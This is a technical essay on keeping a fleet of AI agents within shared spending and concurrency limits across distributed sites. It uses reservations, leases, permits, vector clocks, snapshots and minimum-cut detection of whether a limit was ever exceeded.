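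An organisation with sites in three regions could also keep a coordinator in each region and have only the three coordinators merge their totals. The lists would then need only three entries for spending. A region that lost its connection would still have its own current total and the last totals it received from the other two. This is probably the best arrangement for most organisations that can't use a single coordinator, because it is simple and needs few messages between regions.

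### What sites can conclude without waiting for each other

If the entries in C's spending list add up to $10,050, C can conclude that the fleet has spent more than $10,000. No later message can change this. But if they add up to $9,000, C can't conclude that spending is still below the limit, because A may have spent another $1,500 that C hasn't heard about.

The *CALM theorem* (short for "consistency as logical monotonicity") generalises this difference. According to *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019), a program has a consistent distributed implementation that needs no coordination if and only if the program is *monotonic*. An implementation is consistent if its final output doesn't depend on the order or timing of messages. A program is monotonic if new information can add to its earlier conclusions but never overturn them.

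Hellerstein and Alvaro illustrate the theorem with two tasks in which machines share parts of a graph. The first is detecting a *deadlock*, in which several operations wait for each other in a circle. A machine that has found such a circle can report it at once, because information from other machines can only reveal more circles. The second is *garbage collection*, which deletes data that nothing uses any more. A machine needs information from all the others before it can delete data, because any one of them might still hold a link to it.

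Concluding that spending has passed τ is like finding a deadlock, and concluding that it is still below τ is like declaring data unused. Coordination here means more than moving data to where a program needs it. Even if A had done all the spending and already had every record, it would still need the other 99 sites to confirm that they had spent nothing before it could conclude that spending was below τ, so it would have to wait during a partition. Hellerstein and Alvaro therefore treat freedom from coordination as equivalent to the ability to keep working during a partition.

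Confirming that a day's spending stayed below the limit requires final counts for that day from all 100 sites. Confirming it while the agents are running also requires the sites to stop spending, or guarantee that they won't exceed set amounts, until the count is complete. The number of open calls can rise above 2,000 and fall back again, so a finding that it is above or below 2,000 may not stay true.

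The formal proof, by Tom Ameloot and colleagues, assumes that messages can take any amount of time. *A Datalog-based Computational Model for Coordination-free, Data-Parallel Systems* (2014) shows that part of the theorem fails if machines work in synchronised rounds and broadcast their messages. Some non-monotonic programs then need no coordination in the theorem's sense, presumably because a machine can infer something when no message has arrived by the end of a round. That inference is less reliable on an ordinary network. *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (Li and Lee, 2025) gives another proof of the theorem, for a model in which machines update and merge copies of shared data, as they do with mergeable counters.

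*Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5* (Meiklejohn, 2026) applies the CALM theorem to AI agents that share a notebook. The agents can work without coordinating if they only add entries, but they need to coordinate if they edit or delete each other's entries. Meiklejohn noted that, as of April 2026, nobody had rigorously applied CALM or CRDTs to agents based on language models.

*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the theorem and gives an example in which "still below" is a safe answer. A program checks whether a counter has reached 10. Normally, a "no" may change later, but if the counter can never go above 9, "no" is final from the start and the program doesn't have to ask anyone. A fleet can get the same certainty about its spending by giving each site a share of the limit that the site can't exceed.

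## Dividing a limit in advance so that the sum cannot exceed it

Agents that check a limit at nearly the same time can exceed it together, as in the earlier example with 1,990 open calls. Programmers call this a *race* because the result depends on the order in which the steps happen to run.

### Three agents and one budget

*Token Budgets*, by Sajjad Khan, reproduces the race with three agents that share a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each agent estimated that its call would cost at most 31 units, checked that the budget could cover this, made the call and then recorded the real cost of 23. All three checked the budget before any had recorded a cost, so together they spent 69 units. If they had run one after another, the third would have found only 14 units left and stopped.

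The remedy is to check the budget and deduct the estimate in one step before the call, with no other agent acting during that step. The deducted amount is a *reservation*. Agents can take reservations from a shared pool protected by a lock, or the program can split the budget among them before they start.

| Budget | Method | Calls made | Units spent | Trials over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Shared pool, no lock | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
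| 60 | Shared pool with a lock | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| 60 | Equal split, 20 each | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| 100 | Equal split, 33 each | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

With a budget of 60, the locked pool has 29 units left after the first reservation and refuses the other two agents. The equal split refuses all three, because each share is only 20 units and each agent's estimate is 31. A pool always admits at least as many calls as a split. At a budget of 80, for example, the pool would cover two reservations, whereas three shares of about 27 would cover none. From 93 upwards, both methods admit all three agents. The advantage of the split is that agents don't need access to anything shared once they have started.

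Khan had turned off the randomness in the model's answers, so the 30 trials in each row were nearly identical. They show how the race works but not how often it would occur in practice. Without a lock, the agents exceeded budgets of 50 and 60 but not 69 or 100, because their three calls totaled 69.

Khan wrote the split version in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects programs that use certain values twice, so a programmer who accidentally gives the same budget to two agents gets an error before the program can run. A correctly locked counter in Python, a more common language for agents, kept to the budget just as well. Rust's advantage here is that the programmer doesn't have to remember to add a lock.

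The same study includes a catalogue of 63 confirmed budget overruns, which Khan collected from the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects. One user reported the largest loss, about $2,150. Of the 110 entries in the wider catalogue, which also covers missing budget features, Khan attributes 27 to retry loops and 11 to agents that delegate work to several others. A second rater agreed only moderately with these causes. Khan searched for terms such as "runaway" and "budget", so the catalogue can't show how common overruns are. A separate search of 20 popular projects, chosen without such terms, found relevant reports in 12, but this doesn't measure how often agents overspend either.

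Other kinds of limits did not prevent overruns in Khan's tests. Three agent frameworks that limited the number of steps and two tools that checked spending only after each call all exceeded a two-cent limit in each of 30 runs.

### The cost of reserving too much or too little

A reservation has to cover the most expensive outcome, so it is usually larger than the actual cost. Across 5,190 calls, Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of about 2.5. A method that adjusted its estimates as it went lowered the median to 2.1. Counting the prompt's tokens exactly before each call brought the ratio close to 1 but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds of delay.

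The effect is clearest near the end of a budget. Khan gave an agent five cents for 40 tasks. It completed 22 of them for 4.04 cents, and the budget check refused the other 18. The average call had cost about 0.18 cents, but reservations were 5.6 times the real cost, or a little over one cent each. The remaining 0.96 cents could have paid for five more calls but couldn't cover a typical reservation.

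In the example fleet, the earlier model request had a maximum cost of $0.156 and a real cost of $0.069. If all 5,000 instances have such a request in progress, the fleet has reserved $780 for calls that will cost $345. If the reservations were 6.2 times the real cost, they would total about $2,140, more than a fifth of the daily limit. Most of this money becomes available again within seconds, so a generous estimate does little harm for most of the day, but it makes agents wait or stop early as the total nears the limit.

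Reserving too little is worse, because then the limit no longer holds. The $0.156 is a maximum only if the output limit also covers the model's hidden reasoning. Khan therefore excludes reasoning models from the guarantee and recommends first setting the provider's cap on reasoning tokens, so that the reservation can include the whole cap. At $15 per million tokens, a cap of 1,024 reasoning tokens adds about 1.5 cents to each reservation. Even then, reservations for calls with long reasoning were 12 to 40 times the real cost.

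### Reserve, call, settle

The full procedure for one call has four steps:

1. Calculate the most that the call can cost, including hidden reasoning.
2. In one uninterrupted step, check that the budget covers this amount, deduct it, and save a record to disk with an identifier for the attempt.
3. Make the call.
4. When the provider reports the real cost, charge that amount and return the rest of the reservation to the budget.

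The identifier makes the last step safe to repeat. If the settlement message arrives twice, the record shows that the site has already settled this attempt.

All agents that share a budget have to reserve from the same record. In *Multi-agent crews and runaway spend*, a discussion on the forum of the agent framework CrewAI, one developer describes a test in which two processes kept separate counters for a shared budget of 500 units and spent 1,000. When both reserved from one shared record, they stopped at exactly 500. The developer builds a tool in this area and gives few details, but the result is expected, since two separate counters that each allow 500 units allow 1,000 in total.

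An agent may keep retrying a refused reservation if the refusal looks like an ordinary error. Another participant in the same discussion suggests that the program return the remaining budget, the estimated cost and a clear statement that a retry isn't allowed. The agent can then choose a cheaper tool or return a partial answer.

A site may crash after sending a call but before learning the result. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system for running agents that saves a record of each planned call, together with its reservation, before sending the call. After a restart, the system uses these records to decide what to do.

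| What the records show | What happens to the reservation |
|---|---|
| No saved intention | There is none, because the system never sent the call |
| A saved intention and proof that the call never started | The system releases it in full |
| A finished call with a known cost | The system charges the cost and releases the rest |
| A call that may have started, with an unknown outcome | The system charges the full amount and doesn't repeat the call automatically |

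The last row matters most because a timeout doesn't prove that the provider did nothing, so releasing the money could let the fleet spend it twice. The system may later correct the record if the provider can supply a receipt. Zhang's system counts calls and tokens rather than money, but the same rule works for money.

This rule conflicts with common advice, also from the CrewAI forum, that reservations should expire so that a crashed process can't hold money forever. For money, an expired reservation should become a charge unless the site can show that it never sent the call. The provider's bill can correct the charge later.

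Returning unused money also depends on accurate usage reports from the provider. In a simulation by Khan, a provider reported only half of the real usage, and 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded their budgets. When it reported a fifth, every session did, by an average of 138%. Checking the true bill after every three calls reduced the average overshoot to 23%. A site that never returns unused money doesn't depend on the reports, but its budget runs out several times faster.

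### Budgets that agents pass on

An agent that starts sub-agents can divide its own budget among them. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, require that the sub-agents' budgets and a reserve, typically 10% to 15%, add up to no more than the parent's budget. When a sub-agent finishes, its unspent money goes back to the parent:

available = reserve + Σ (bⱼ − cⱼ), summed over all finished sub-agents j,

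where bⱼ is a sub-agent's budget and cⱼ is what it spent. Suppose a parent with $10 keeps $1 and gives $3 to each of three sub-agents. If the first finishes after spending $2, the parent has $2 available for the others. Sub-agents can divide their budgets in the same way. If every agent stays within its budget, the whole family stays within the $10, however many levels it has.

That condition doesn't hold automatically. Ye and Tan ran 50 research tasks with three agents each, and the budgets the system handed out never exceeded the parent's. But one agent used 56,000 tokens of a 40,000-token budget before the system stopped it. The system could count a call's tokens only after the call ended, so it could block the next call but not the one that exceeded the budget. Each agent therefore still has to reserve tokens before each call. When Khan added such a check to Agent Contracts, it stayed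 within the budget in every trial, as did the Rust program and the locked Python counter.

### Moving shares between machines

In *The Escrow Transactional Method* (1986), O'Neil proposed reservations for database operations that take a long time, such as a sale that waits for a person's approval. Locking the stock record until the sale is complete would hold up every other sale. O'Neil's method instead sets aside the requested quantity and tracks the lowest and highest levels the stock could end up at, depending on which pending operations succeed.

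Suppose there are 100 items in stock and a first sale sets aside 50. The stock will end up between 50 and 100. The database rejects a second sale of 50 that must leave at least 20, because the stock could fall to zero. It accepts a third sale of 20 that must leave at least 30. For spending, the highest possible value must stay within the limit. If the fleet has a $10,000 limit and has settled $9,000 and reserved $780, its spending from these calls will end up between $9,000 and $9,780, so it can reserve another $220.

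O'Neil's method keeps these figures in one database. *The Demarcation Protocol* (Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina, 1994) gives each machine a local limit instead. Its first example is two air bases with 80 planes each, which must together keep at least 100. If each base keeps at least 50, it can send away 30 without asking the other.

Sites can also change their limits while they work. A site can lower its spending limit at any time, but it can raise it only after another site has lowered its own by the same amount. For example, suppose sites A and B share $200 equally, and A has spent $95 and B $20. A can raise its $100 limit only after B has lowered its own.

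| Step | A's limit | B's limit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A asks B for $30 | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| B lowers its limit and sends A a message | $100 | $70 | $170 |
| A receives the message and raises its limit | $130 | $70 | $200 |

The sum never exceeds $200. If the message is late, A has to wait for the $30, but both sites can keep spending within their limits. If the network loses the message, the $30 remains unusable. Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina prove that the limit holds even if messages are lost or arrive out of order. Their proof assumes that each message is counted only once, so A has to recognise duplicates to avoid adding the $30 twice.

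In a calculation for two machines, the protocol handled 563 operations a second when the operations were short and all stayed within local limits, compared with 308 for *two-phase commit*, in which both machines have to agree on every update. With longer operations, the gain was about 25%. Machines may keep requesting room from each other when none is left, so a machine should wait for some time after a refusal.

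*Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015) combines O'Neil's idea with the mergeable counters described earlier. It treats the distance between a counter and its bound as a number of *rights* that the copies divide among themselves. A counter at 40 that must not fall below 10 has 30 rights, so three copies could hold ten each. Subtracting five uses five of a copy's rights, and adding five creates five more. A copy with too few rights for an operation must refuse it or obtain more from another copy.

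Mergeable counters can also handle lost and repeated transfers. Suppose B keeps a running total of what it has given A and sends that total with each transfer. After transfers of $30 and $20, the second message contains $50, so A ends up with the right amount even if the first message was lost or the second arrives twice.

Some limits apply to a rate rather than a total. Raghavan and colleagues' *Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting* (2007) describes sites that hold their combined network traffic to one rate by exchanging estimates of demand and adjusting their shares. The shares follow demand closely, but the combined rate can briefly exceed the limit because the estimates are slightly out of date.

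A firm limit of $1,000 in any 60 minutes needs fixed shares. Each site in the example fleet could have an allowance that refills at $9 an hour and never holds more than $1. In any hour, a site can then spend at most the $1 it started with plus the $9 that arrived, so 100 sites can spend at most $1,000. This holds only if sites don't return unused reservations to the allowance, since a refund from an earlier call would let a site spend more than $10 in an hour. Idle sites also waste their shares.

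### Why leases keep the total within the limit

A *lease* is a share of the limit that the coordinator gives one site to use without asking again. Each site makes its reservations from its lease, so most calls don't have to wait for the coordinator.

For each site i, let Gᵢ be the total amount that the coordinator has granted it, and Hᵢ the total that the coordinator has received back. Let gᵢ be what the site has received and hᵢ what it has given up. The limit is τ. The coordinator and the sites follow three rules:

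1. The coordinator saves each grant before sending it, and never lets Σ(Gᵢ − Hᵢ) exceed τ.
2. A site subtracts returned money from its lease before sending the message, and both sides count each message only once.
3. A site's settled costs and current reservations never add up to more than gᵢ − hᵢ.

A site can't have received more than the coordinator granted, so gᵢ ≤ Gᵢ. The coordinator can't have received back more than the site gave up, so Hᵢ ≤ hᵢ. If every reservation covers the real cost of its call, then at every moment

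spending at site i ≤ gᵢ − hᵢ ≤ Gᵢ − Hᵢ.

Adding this up over all sites gives

total spending ≤ Σ(Gᵢ − Hᵢ) ≤ τ.

The proof doesn't use clocks or assume anything about how long messages take. A delayed grant makes gᵢ smaller than Gᵢ, and a delayed return makes Hᵢ smaller than hᵢ. Either delay can temporarily keep the fleet from spending the full limit, but neither lets it exceed the limit.

The proof fails if reservations are too small. Suppose hidden reasoning raises the cost of a request from $0.156 to $1 while all 5,000 instances have one in progress. The fleet has reserved $780 but will spend $5,000, so the total could pass the limit by up to $4,220 even if every site stops sending new requests. If the limit is daily, each lease must also specify the day it applies to, so that no site can carry unused money past midnight.

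*Token Budgets* outlines a lease service of this kind for agents on several machines but leaves building and testing it to future work.

### How large a lease should be

Money leased to an idle site is *stranded*, because other sites can't use it. In the worst case for the example fleet, nearly every site holds an untouched lease while a few busy sites have run out. Smaller leases strand less money but require more requests, and they run out sooner if the coordinator fails.

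| Lease | Requests to hand out $10,000 | Most that can be stranded | Time until empty at the permitted pace | Time until empty in a burst of $50 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 200 | $5,000 | 12 hours | 100 seconds |
| $5 | 2,000 | $500 | 72 minutes | 10 seconds |

With $50 leases, the fleet may have to stop after spending only half of its limit. Leases of $5 avoid this, and the 2,000 requests they require are a small load, averaging one every 43 seconds. A site can also request its next lease shortly before the current one runs out, so that its agents don't have to wait.

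However, the size of reservations limits how small a lease can be. If all 50 instances at a site each make a request with a maximum cost of $0.156, they need $7.80 in reservations. One $5 lease covers only 32 of them, so a busy site needs two leases. Calls are using the reserved money, so it isn't stranded, but much of it becomes free again when they end. The figures in the table hold only if a site returns any free money beyond the size of one lease.

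The coordinator can combine the advantages of both sizes by shrinking the leases during the day. It starts with $50 leases. When it has nothing left to hand out, it halves the lease size and asks every site to return any free money above the new size. Leaving aside refunds from reservations, this gives the following figures:

| Lease | New leases of this size | Most that can be stranded when the coordinator runs out | Spent or reserved by then, at least |
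|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 200 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| $25 | up to 100 | $2,500 | $7,500 |
| $12.50 | up to 100 | $1,250 | $8,750 |
| $6.25 | up to 100 | $625 | $9,375 |

Each halving returns at most enough money for 100 new leases, so the whole day takes at most 500 leases. Using $6.25 leases from the start would take 1,600 leases. Including replies and the three recalls, shrinking the leases takes about 1,600 messages instead of 3,200.

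Shrinking only the new leases would be much less effective, because a site that has been idle since the morning would still hold its original $50. If a site can't be reached during a recall, its old lease can't be reassigned, but total spending still can't exceed the limit.

An expiry time is of limited use when a lease is for money. It can make a site stop spending, but it doesn't show how much the site has already spent. If a site crashes, the coordinator has to treat the site's whole lease as spent until it can read the site's records.

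### Permits for open calls

For the shared tool, the coordinator can hand out 2,000 *permits*, each allowing one open call. A call takes a permit when it starts and frees it when it ends, so the same permits can be reused all day. Sites lend each other permits the same way they lend money.

Fixed shares of 20 permits would waste much of the tool's capacity. In the earlier example of uneven load, ten busy sites needed 60 calls each and the other 90 needed five. The busy sites would have to hold back 400 calls while the other sites had 1,350 unused permits. Even when every site averages 15 open calls and the calls start independently, nearly 5% of new calls would arrive when all 20 permits at their site are in use. These calls wait for a permit from elsewhere, which usually takes one round trip.

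A crashed site would keep its permits forever, so permits need to expire. Suppose each permit lasts 60 seconds and every site renews all of its permits with one message every 20 seconds. The fleet sends only five renewals a second. If a site stops renewing, the coordinator can give its permits to other sites after 60 seconds. Unlike spent money, a permit can be reused once its call has ended.

A call has to end before the site's permit expires. If calls to the tool take up to 30 seconds, a site may start one only when its permit has at least 30 seconds left. Closing the connection early isn't enough, because the tool may keep working on an abandoned request.

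The expiry rule should specify a duration rather than a time of day. Suppose a permit expires at 12:01:00 and the site's clock is five seconds slow. The coordinator gives the permit to another site at 12:01:00, but the first site keeps using it for five more seconds, so two calls can be open on one permit. Ye and Tan also base their contracts on durations and calculate any deadline from the starting time.

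If a permit lasts 60 seconds, the site starts counting when it sends its request, and the coordinator starts when it grants the request, which is always later. As long as both clocks run at the same rate, the site stops using the permit before the coordinator gives it away, however long the messages take and even if the clocks show times hours apart.

Real clocks run at slightly different rates. If each gains or loses at most 0.01%, the site's 60 seconds may really last 60.006 seconds, while the coordinator's may last only 59.994. The coordinator can make up for this by waiting another 12 milliseconds.

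Pausing the virtual machine that runs the site can cause a larger error. The machine's clock may stop during the pause, so when it resumes, the site may use a permit that now belongs to another site. To prevent this, the coordinator can increase a number on each permit whenever it reassigns the permit, and the tool, or a gateway in front of it, can reject any call with an old number.

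## Deciding from message order whether the limit was ever exceeded

Permits keep the number of open calls within the limit only if every call needs one. Suppose the example fleet has no permits, the shared tool fails at 12:05, and its owner asks whether the agents ever had more than 2,000 calls open at once. Each site has a log that lists, in order, the calls it opened and closed and the messages it sent and received. Timestamps could narrow the answer, but an investigator who doesn't trust them can use only the messages to work out the order of events at different sites.

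### Vector clocks

A *vector clock* shows which events happened before which others. Colin Fidge and Friedemann Mattern described it in the late 1980s. Each site keeps a list with one number per site, all starting at zero, and follows three rules:

1. When one of its calls opens or closes, it adds one to its own entry.
2. It attaches the list to every message it sends to another site.
3. When it receives a message, it compares the two lists and keeps the larger value for each entry.

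The original version also counts sent and received messages as events. In *Detection of Global State Predicates* (1991), Marzullo and Neiger count only the events that could change the answer, as in the first rule. The list works like the mergeable spending counter, except that its entries count events instead of dollars.

Suppose an investigator picks one local state from each site, and let Vᵢ be the list that site i had in that state. The states form a consistent global state exactly when

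Vᵢ[i] ≥ Vⱼ[i] for every pair of sites i and j.

If this fails, the state of site j depends on an event at site i that the chosen state of site i leaves out.

In the 12:00 handover, A closed 20 calls, which changed its list from (0, 0) to (20, 0), and then sent B a message. After receiving it, B opened 20 calls, and its list became (20, 20). The coordinator read A before the handover and B after it. A's entry is 0 in the list read from A but 20 in the list read from B, so the coordinator can reject the false total of 60. If it had read A after the 20 calls closed, the lists would have passed the test and the total would have been 40.

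Lamport's earlier logical clock gives each event a single number. If one event happened before another, its number is lower, but a lower number doesn't prove that it happened before. With vector clocks, one event's timestamp is lower than another's if and only if it happened before the other, so they also show when two events are concurrent.

With 100 sites, each message carries about 800 extra bytes. A separate entry for each of the 5,000 instances would raise that to 40 kilobytes, so keeping one list per site is better.

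### What a snapshot can settle

Vector clocks let an investigator check readings after taking them. In 1985, Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots*, described a way to collect a consistent state from a running system without stopping it. It uses a special message called a *marker*:

1. One site records its own state and sends a marker to every other site before sending anything else.
2. When another site receives its first marker, it records its state and also sends a marker to every other site before sending anything else.
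3. After recording its state, each site also records the messages that arrive from every other site before that site's marker does. These messages were in transit.

The method assumes that messages between two sites arrive in the order they were sent. If A sends B a message after recording its state, A's marker arrives first, so B has already recorded its own state when it receives the message. The snapshot therefore can't show a message as received but not sent. *Asynchronous Checkpoint for Eventually Consistent Databases* (2025) mentions variants for networks that reorder messages. It also notes that each machine must record its state in one uninterrupted step, which would hold up a database's transactions. A site that only records a count can do this instantly.

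Messages in transit matter when sites transfer part of a limit. In the earlier example, B lowered its spending limit from $100 to $70 and sent A the other $30. A snapshot taken before the message arrived would record $100 at A, $70 at B and $30 in transit, which adds up to the correct $200.

A consistent snapshot can show a state that never occurred. Suppose agent A has three open calls when it records its state and sends a marker to agent B. A then closes its calls, B opens three, and only then does the marker reach B. The snapshot shows six open calls, although there were never more than three. Chandy and Lamport proved that the recorded state could have occurred. The events during the snapshot can always be put in an order that fits the messages, passes through the recorded state and leads to the same final state.

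Such a snapshot is good enough for a *stable* condition, one that stays true once it becomes true. If the condition holds in the snapshot, it also holds when the snapshot ends. If it doesn't, it was false when the snapshot began but may have become true since.

Overspending is stable until the counters reset at midnight, but ordinary readings of a counter that only grows give the same two guarantees as a snapshot. Snapshots are more useful for conditions that involve several sites, such as a deadlock between two sites that each hold permits the other needs. Even then, two rounds of ordinary readings are enough if none of the values involved changes once the condition holds, as Atreya, Mittal and colleagues (2007) showed in *Efficient detection of a locally stable predicate in a distributed system*. The values must be the same in both rounds, and the second round must cover every event that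 happened before an event in the first.

The number of open calls can exceed the limit and then fall back below it. The peak at 12:05 lasted a tenth of a second, so snapshots taken once a second would usually miss it. Even if a snapshot showed more than 2,000 open calls, it would prove only that the total could have been that high.

### Possible and definite excesses

In 1991, Cooper and Marzullo introduced two answers to this kind of question, *possibly* and *definitely*. *Efficient Detection of Global Properties in Distributed Systems Using Partial-Order Methods* (Stoller, Unnikrishnan and Liu, 2000) defines both. A condition *possibly* held if the system passes through a state that meets it in at least one ordering of the events that fits the messages. It *definitely* held if the system passes through such a state in every ordering that fits, though the state can differ from one ordering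 to another.

Suppose instances A and B each start with no open calls, open three in one step, and later close all three in one step. Together they should have no more than five open at once. The table shows the total number of open calls for every combination of local states.

| | B before its calls | B during its calls | B after its calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A before its calls** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
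| **A during its calls** | 3 | **6** | 3 |
| **A after its calls** | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Every ordering of the four events is a path from the top left to the bottom right. An event at A moves the path one cell down, and an event at B moves it one cell to the right. The instances exceed their limit only if the path goes through the middle cell.

| Messages | Orderings that fit | Orderings that reach 6 | Answer |
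|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | Possible but not definite |
| A messages B after A's calls end and before B's begin | 1 | 0 | Impossible |
| A messages B once A's calls are open; B then opens its own and replies; A closes its calls after the reply | 2 | 2 | Definite |

Without messages, either A or B may have finished before the other started, so we can't be certain that the limit was exceeded. They overlap in four of the six possible orderings, but the orderings may not be equally likely, so the probability that it was exceeded isn't necessarily two thirds.

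In the second case, B can't open its calls until A's have ended. The only path left goes down the first column and then along the bottom row, so the total never exceeds three. In the third case, the messages force the path down one cell and then to the right, into the middle.

This approach also settles the question for both handovers between sites A and B. At 12:00, B opened its calls only after A had closed its own, so the total never exceeded 40. At 12:05, A opened 20 calls before sending the message that made B close 20. Each site must have had 30 calls open in between, so the total definitely reached 60. We can establish this from the logs even though the peak lasted less time than the difference between the sites' clocks.

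Marzullo and Neiger search the grid one level at a time, where each level contains the states reached after the same number of events. To test for *possibly*, they look for any state that meets the condition. To test for *definitely*, they delete every state that meets it and continue only from the others. If this leaves a level empty, every path meets the condition. In the third case, the only state after two events has a total of six, so deleting it empties the level and the limit was definitely exceeded.

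The grid has one dimension per site, so it quickly becomes too large to search in full. If each site's count changes 15 times a second, one minute of logs gives each site 901 local states. If the 100 sites exchange no messages, those states can combine in 901^100 ways, or about 10^295. Stoller and colleagues reduce the search by skipping orderings that can't change the answer. This made the test for *possibly* more than 700 times faster in one example and more than 70 times in another, but neither speedup would make much difference with 10^295 combinations.

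### Finding the highest possible total with a minimum cut

Chase and Garg (1995) proved in *On Techniques and their Limitations for the Global Predicate Detection Problem* that deciding whether any consistent state meets a given condition is *NP-complete* in general, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Limits on sums are an exception because the investigator needs only the highest total that any consistent state allows. If that total is at most 2,000, the fleet never exceeded the limit.

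*Detecting Relational Global Predicates in Distributed Systems* (Tomlinson and Garg, 1993) gave an efficient method for determining whether the sum of two values exceeded a constant. *Monitoring Functions on Global States of Distributed Programs* (Tomlinson and Garg, 1994) gave algorithms that do this for a sum over any number of processes. Another approach turns the problem into one about flow through a network. Groselj used it in 1993 for items carried in messages, and Chase and Garg used it for values held at the processes.

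In a network of pipes, each pipe has a capacity, and liquid flows from sources to sinks. A *cut* separates the sources from the sinks, and its capacity is the total capacity of the pipes that cross it from the source side to the sink side. The *maximum flow* always equals the capacity of the smallest cut, so a program can find that cut by calculating the maximum flow.

Wu and Chen, in *On Detection of Bounded Global Predicates*, give a version of the method that finds both the lowest and the highest possible totals. To find the highest number of open calls:

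1. Draw a point for each event, plus a start and an end point for each site. The start points are the sources and the end points the sinks.
2. Draw a pipe between each pair of consecutive points at a site. If the site had x calls open between them, the pipe's capacity is M − x, where M is the highest count at any site.
3. For each message, draw a pipe of capacity zero from the sending event to the receiving event.
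4. Add a pipe of infinite capacity in the opposite direction to every pipe drawn so far.
5. Calculate the cost of the cheapest cut. With k sites, the highest possible total is kM minus this cost.

The pipes with infinite capacity exclude impossible states. If a cut put an event on the source side and something that happened before it on the sink side, it would cross one of these pipes and could not be the minimum cut. Every remaining cut crosses exactly one pipe per site and represents one consistent global state. Its capacity is kM minus the total number of open calls in that state, so the minimum cut gives the highest total.

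For the small example, M is 3, and each instance has two events and three pipes.

| Pipe at A or B | Open calls | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| From the start to the opening of the calls | 0 | 3 |
| From the opening to the closing | 3 | 0 |
| From the closing to the end | 0 | 3 |

Without messages, nothing can flow past the middle pipe at either instance. The maximum flow is zero, so the highest possible total is 2 × 3 − 0 = 6.

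Now suppose A closes its calls and then sends B a message, which B receives before opening its own calls. We can treat the sending as part of A's closing event and the receipt as part of B's opening event. The fourth step then adds an infinite pipe from B's opening to A's closing. Three units can flow from B's start to B's opening, through the new pipe to A's closing, and on to A's end. This is the maximum flow, so the highest possible total is 6 − 3 = 3, as in the grid.

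For n events, Wu and Chen's method takes O(n² log n) time. At a steady 1,500 open calls, one minute of the example fleet's logs contains about 90,000 changes, so the method needs at most roughly 10^11 steps, up to a constant factor. A computer can do that many steps, but it can't search through 10^295 states. An hour of logs would take nearly 5,000 times as long as a minute, so the investigator should concentrate on the minutes before the failure.

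The method can determine only whether the fleet *possibly* exceeded the limit. Whether the fleet *definitely* exceeded it depends on the highest total along each ordering, which the minimum cut doesn't give.

Wu and Chen also include amounts in transit, so an investigator can check that borrowed permits never disappear or multiply. Suppose A has 30 permits and B has 10, and A lends B 20. The method adds 20 to A's counts after A sends the message and subtracts 20 from B's counts after the message arrives. The adjusted counts stay at 30 and 10 throughout the transfer, so the total is always 40. If the lowest and highest possible totals for the whole fleet are both 2,000, the permits added up correctly in every state the logs allow.

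### Why an exact total is harder than a limit

Suppose each of 100 sites makes one charge, the charges all differ, and no messages connect the sites. Any group of sites may have made their charges before the others, so the total could have been exactly $5,000 at some point if and only if some of the charges add up to exactly $5,000. Deciding whether they do is the *subset sum* problem, which is NP-complete. *Techniques for Analyzing Distributed Computations* (Mittal, 2002) uses this argument to prove that detecting an exact total is NP-complete even if each process has only one event and sends no messages. *Detection of Summative Global Predicates* (1997) also has a proof for exact totals.

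To find out whether the total could have exceeded $5,000, the investigator only has to add up all 100 charges. The sum is the highest possible total, so the other combinations don't need to be checked. It doesn't show which lower totals were possible.

The difficulty depends on how large the numbers are. In this example, a program could work out which of the million whole-cent totals up to $10,000 are possible in well under a minute. That would be impractical if the amounts had dozens of digits.

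Exact totals are also easy to detect when each event changes the total by at most one, as the start or end of a call does. Mittal shows that if such a total starts at or below k and could have reached k or more, it could also have been exactly k, because it can't skip a value. The investigator can therefore use the maximum-flow method to determine whether exactly 2,000 calls could have been open. This doesn't work for spending, because a charge of several cents can skip values.

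### Storing the logs of a running fleet

A monitor that runs alongside the agents can't always discard old states, because a late message may show that they could have coincided with new ones. Marzullo and Neiger let the monitor discard a state of site A once every other site's latest vector clock includes a later event at A. After that, no new state could have coincided with the old one.

This works well only if every site regularly learns about every other. One site that receives no messages prevents the monitor from discarding the other sites' states. Marzullo and Neiger point out that the storage needed has no upper bound if messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive.

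With 1,500 changes a second and an 800-byte clock for each, the example fleet would produce 1.2 megabytes of clock data a second, or about 100 gigabytes a day. Sending only the changed entries would reduce this considerably.

Simpler conditions can also take a lot of time and memory to monitor. *Distributed Algorithms for Detecting Conjunctive Predicates* (Garg and Chase, 1995) studies conditions that require something to be true at every process at once, such as every site having more than 20 open calls. One of its algorithms spreads the work across the processes and takes O(n²m) time and space, for n processes that each send up to m messages. Tomlinson and Garg's method for two values adds only four integers to each message, however many processes the system has.

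### When agents seldom exchange messages

If no messages connect the sites, any state of one site can be combined with any state of another. The highest possible total is then the sum of the sites' separate peaks, which can be found without calculating a maximum flow.

This sum is much too high. In the earlier steady case, where each site averages 15 open calls, the true total stays near 1,500. But each site's count peaks at about 26 in a typical minute, so the peaks sum to about 2,600. Over an hour, each site peaks at about 33, and the sum is about 3,300. The answer would be "possibly exceeded" for almost every minute of the day, although the fleet never came close to 2,000.

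If each instance kept a separate log and nothing recorded the order of events across instances within a site, the highest possible total would be even larger. It would be at least 5,000 if every instance had at least one call open at some point.

The *definitely* test has the opposite problem and can miss a real overrun. If every site starts and ends with no open calls, the logs are consistent with an ordering in which each site finishes all its calls before the next site begins. In that ordering, the total never exceeds the highest count at any single site. The fleet could therefore have had 3,000 calls open for several minutes without any proof of it in the logs.

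Extra messages can narrow down which local states could have occurred together. For example, a coordinator could send a request to all 100 sites every second and start the next round only after every site has replied. If each request and reply carries a vector clock, anything a site does before replying in one round happens before anything another site does after receiving the next request. A consistent global state can then include only local states from the same round or two neighbouring rounds.

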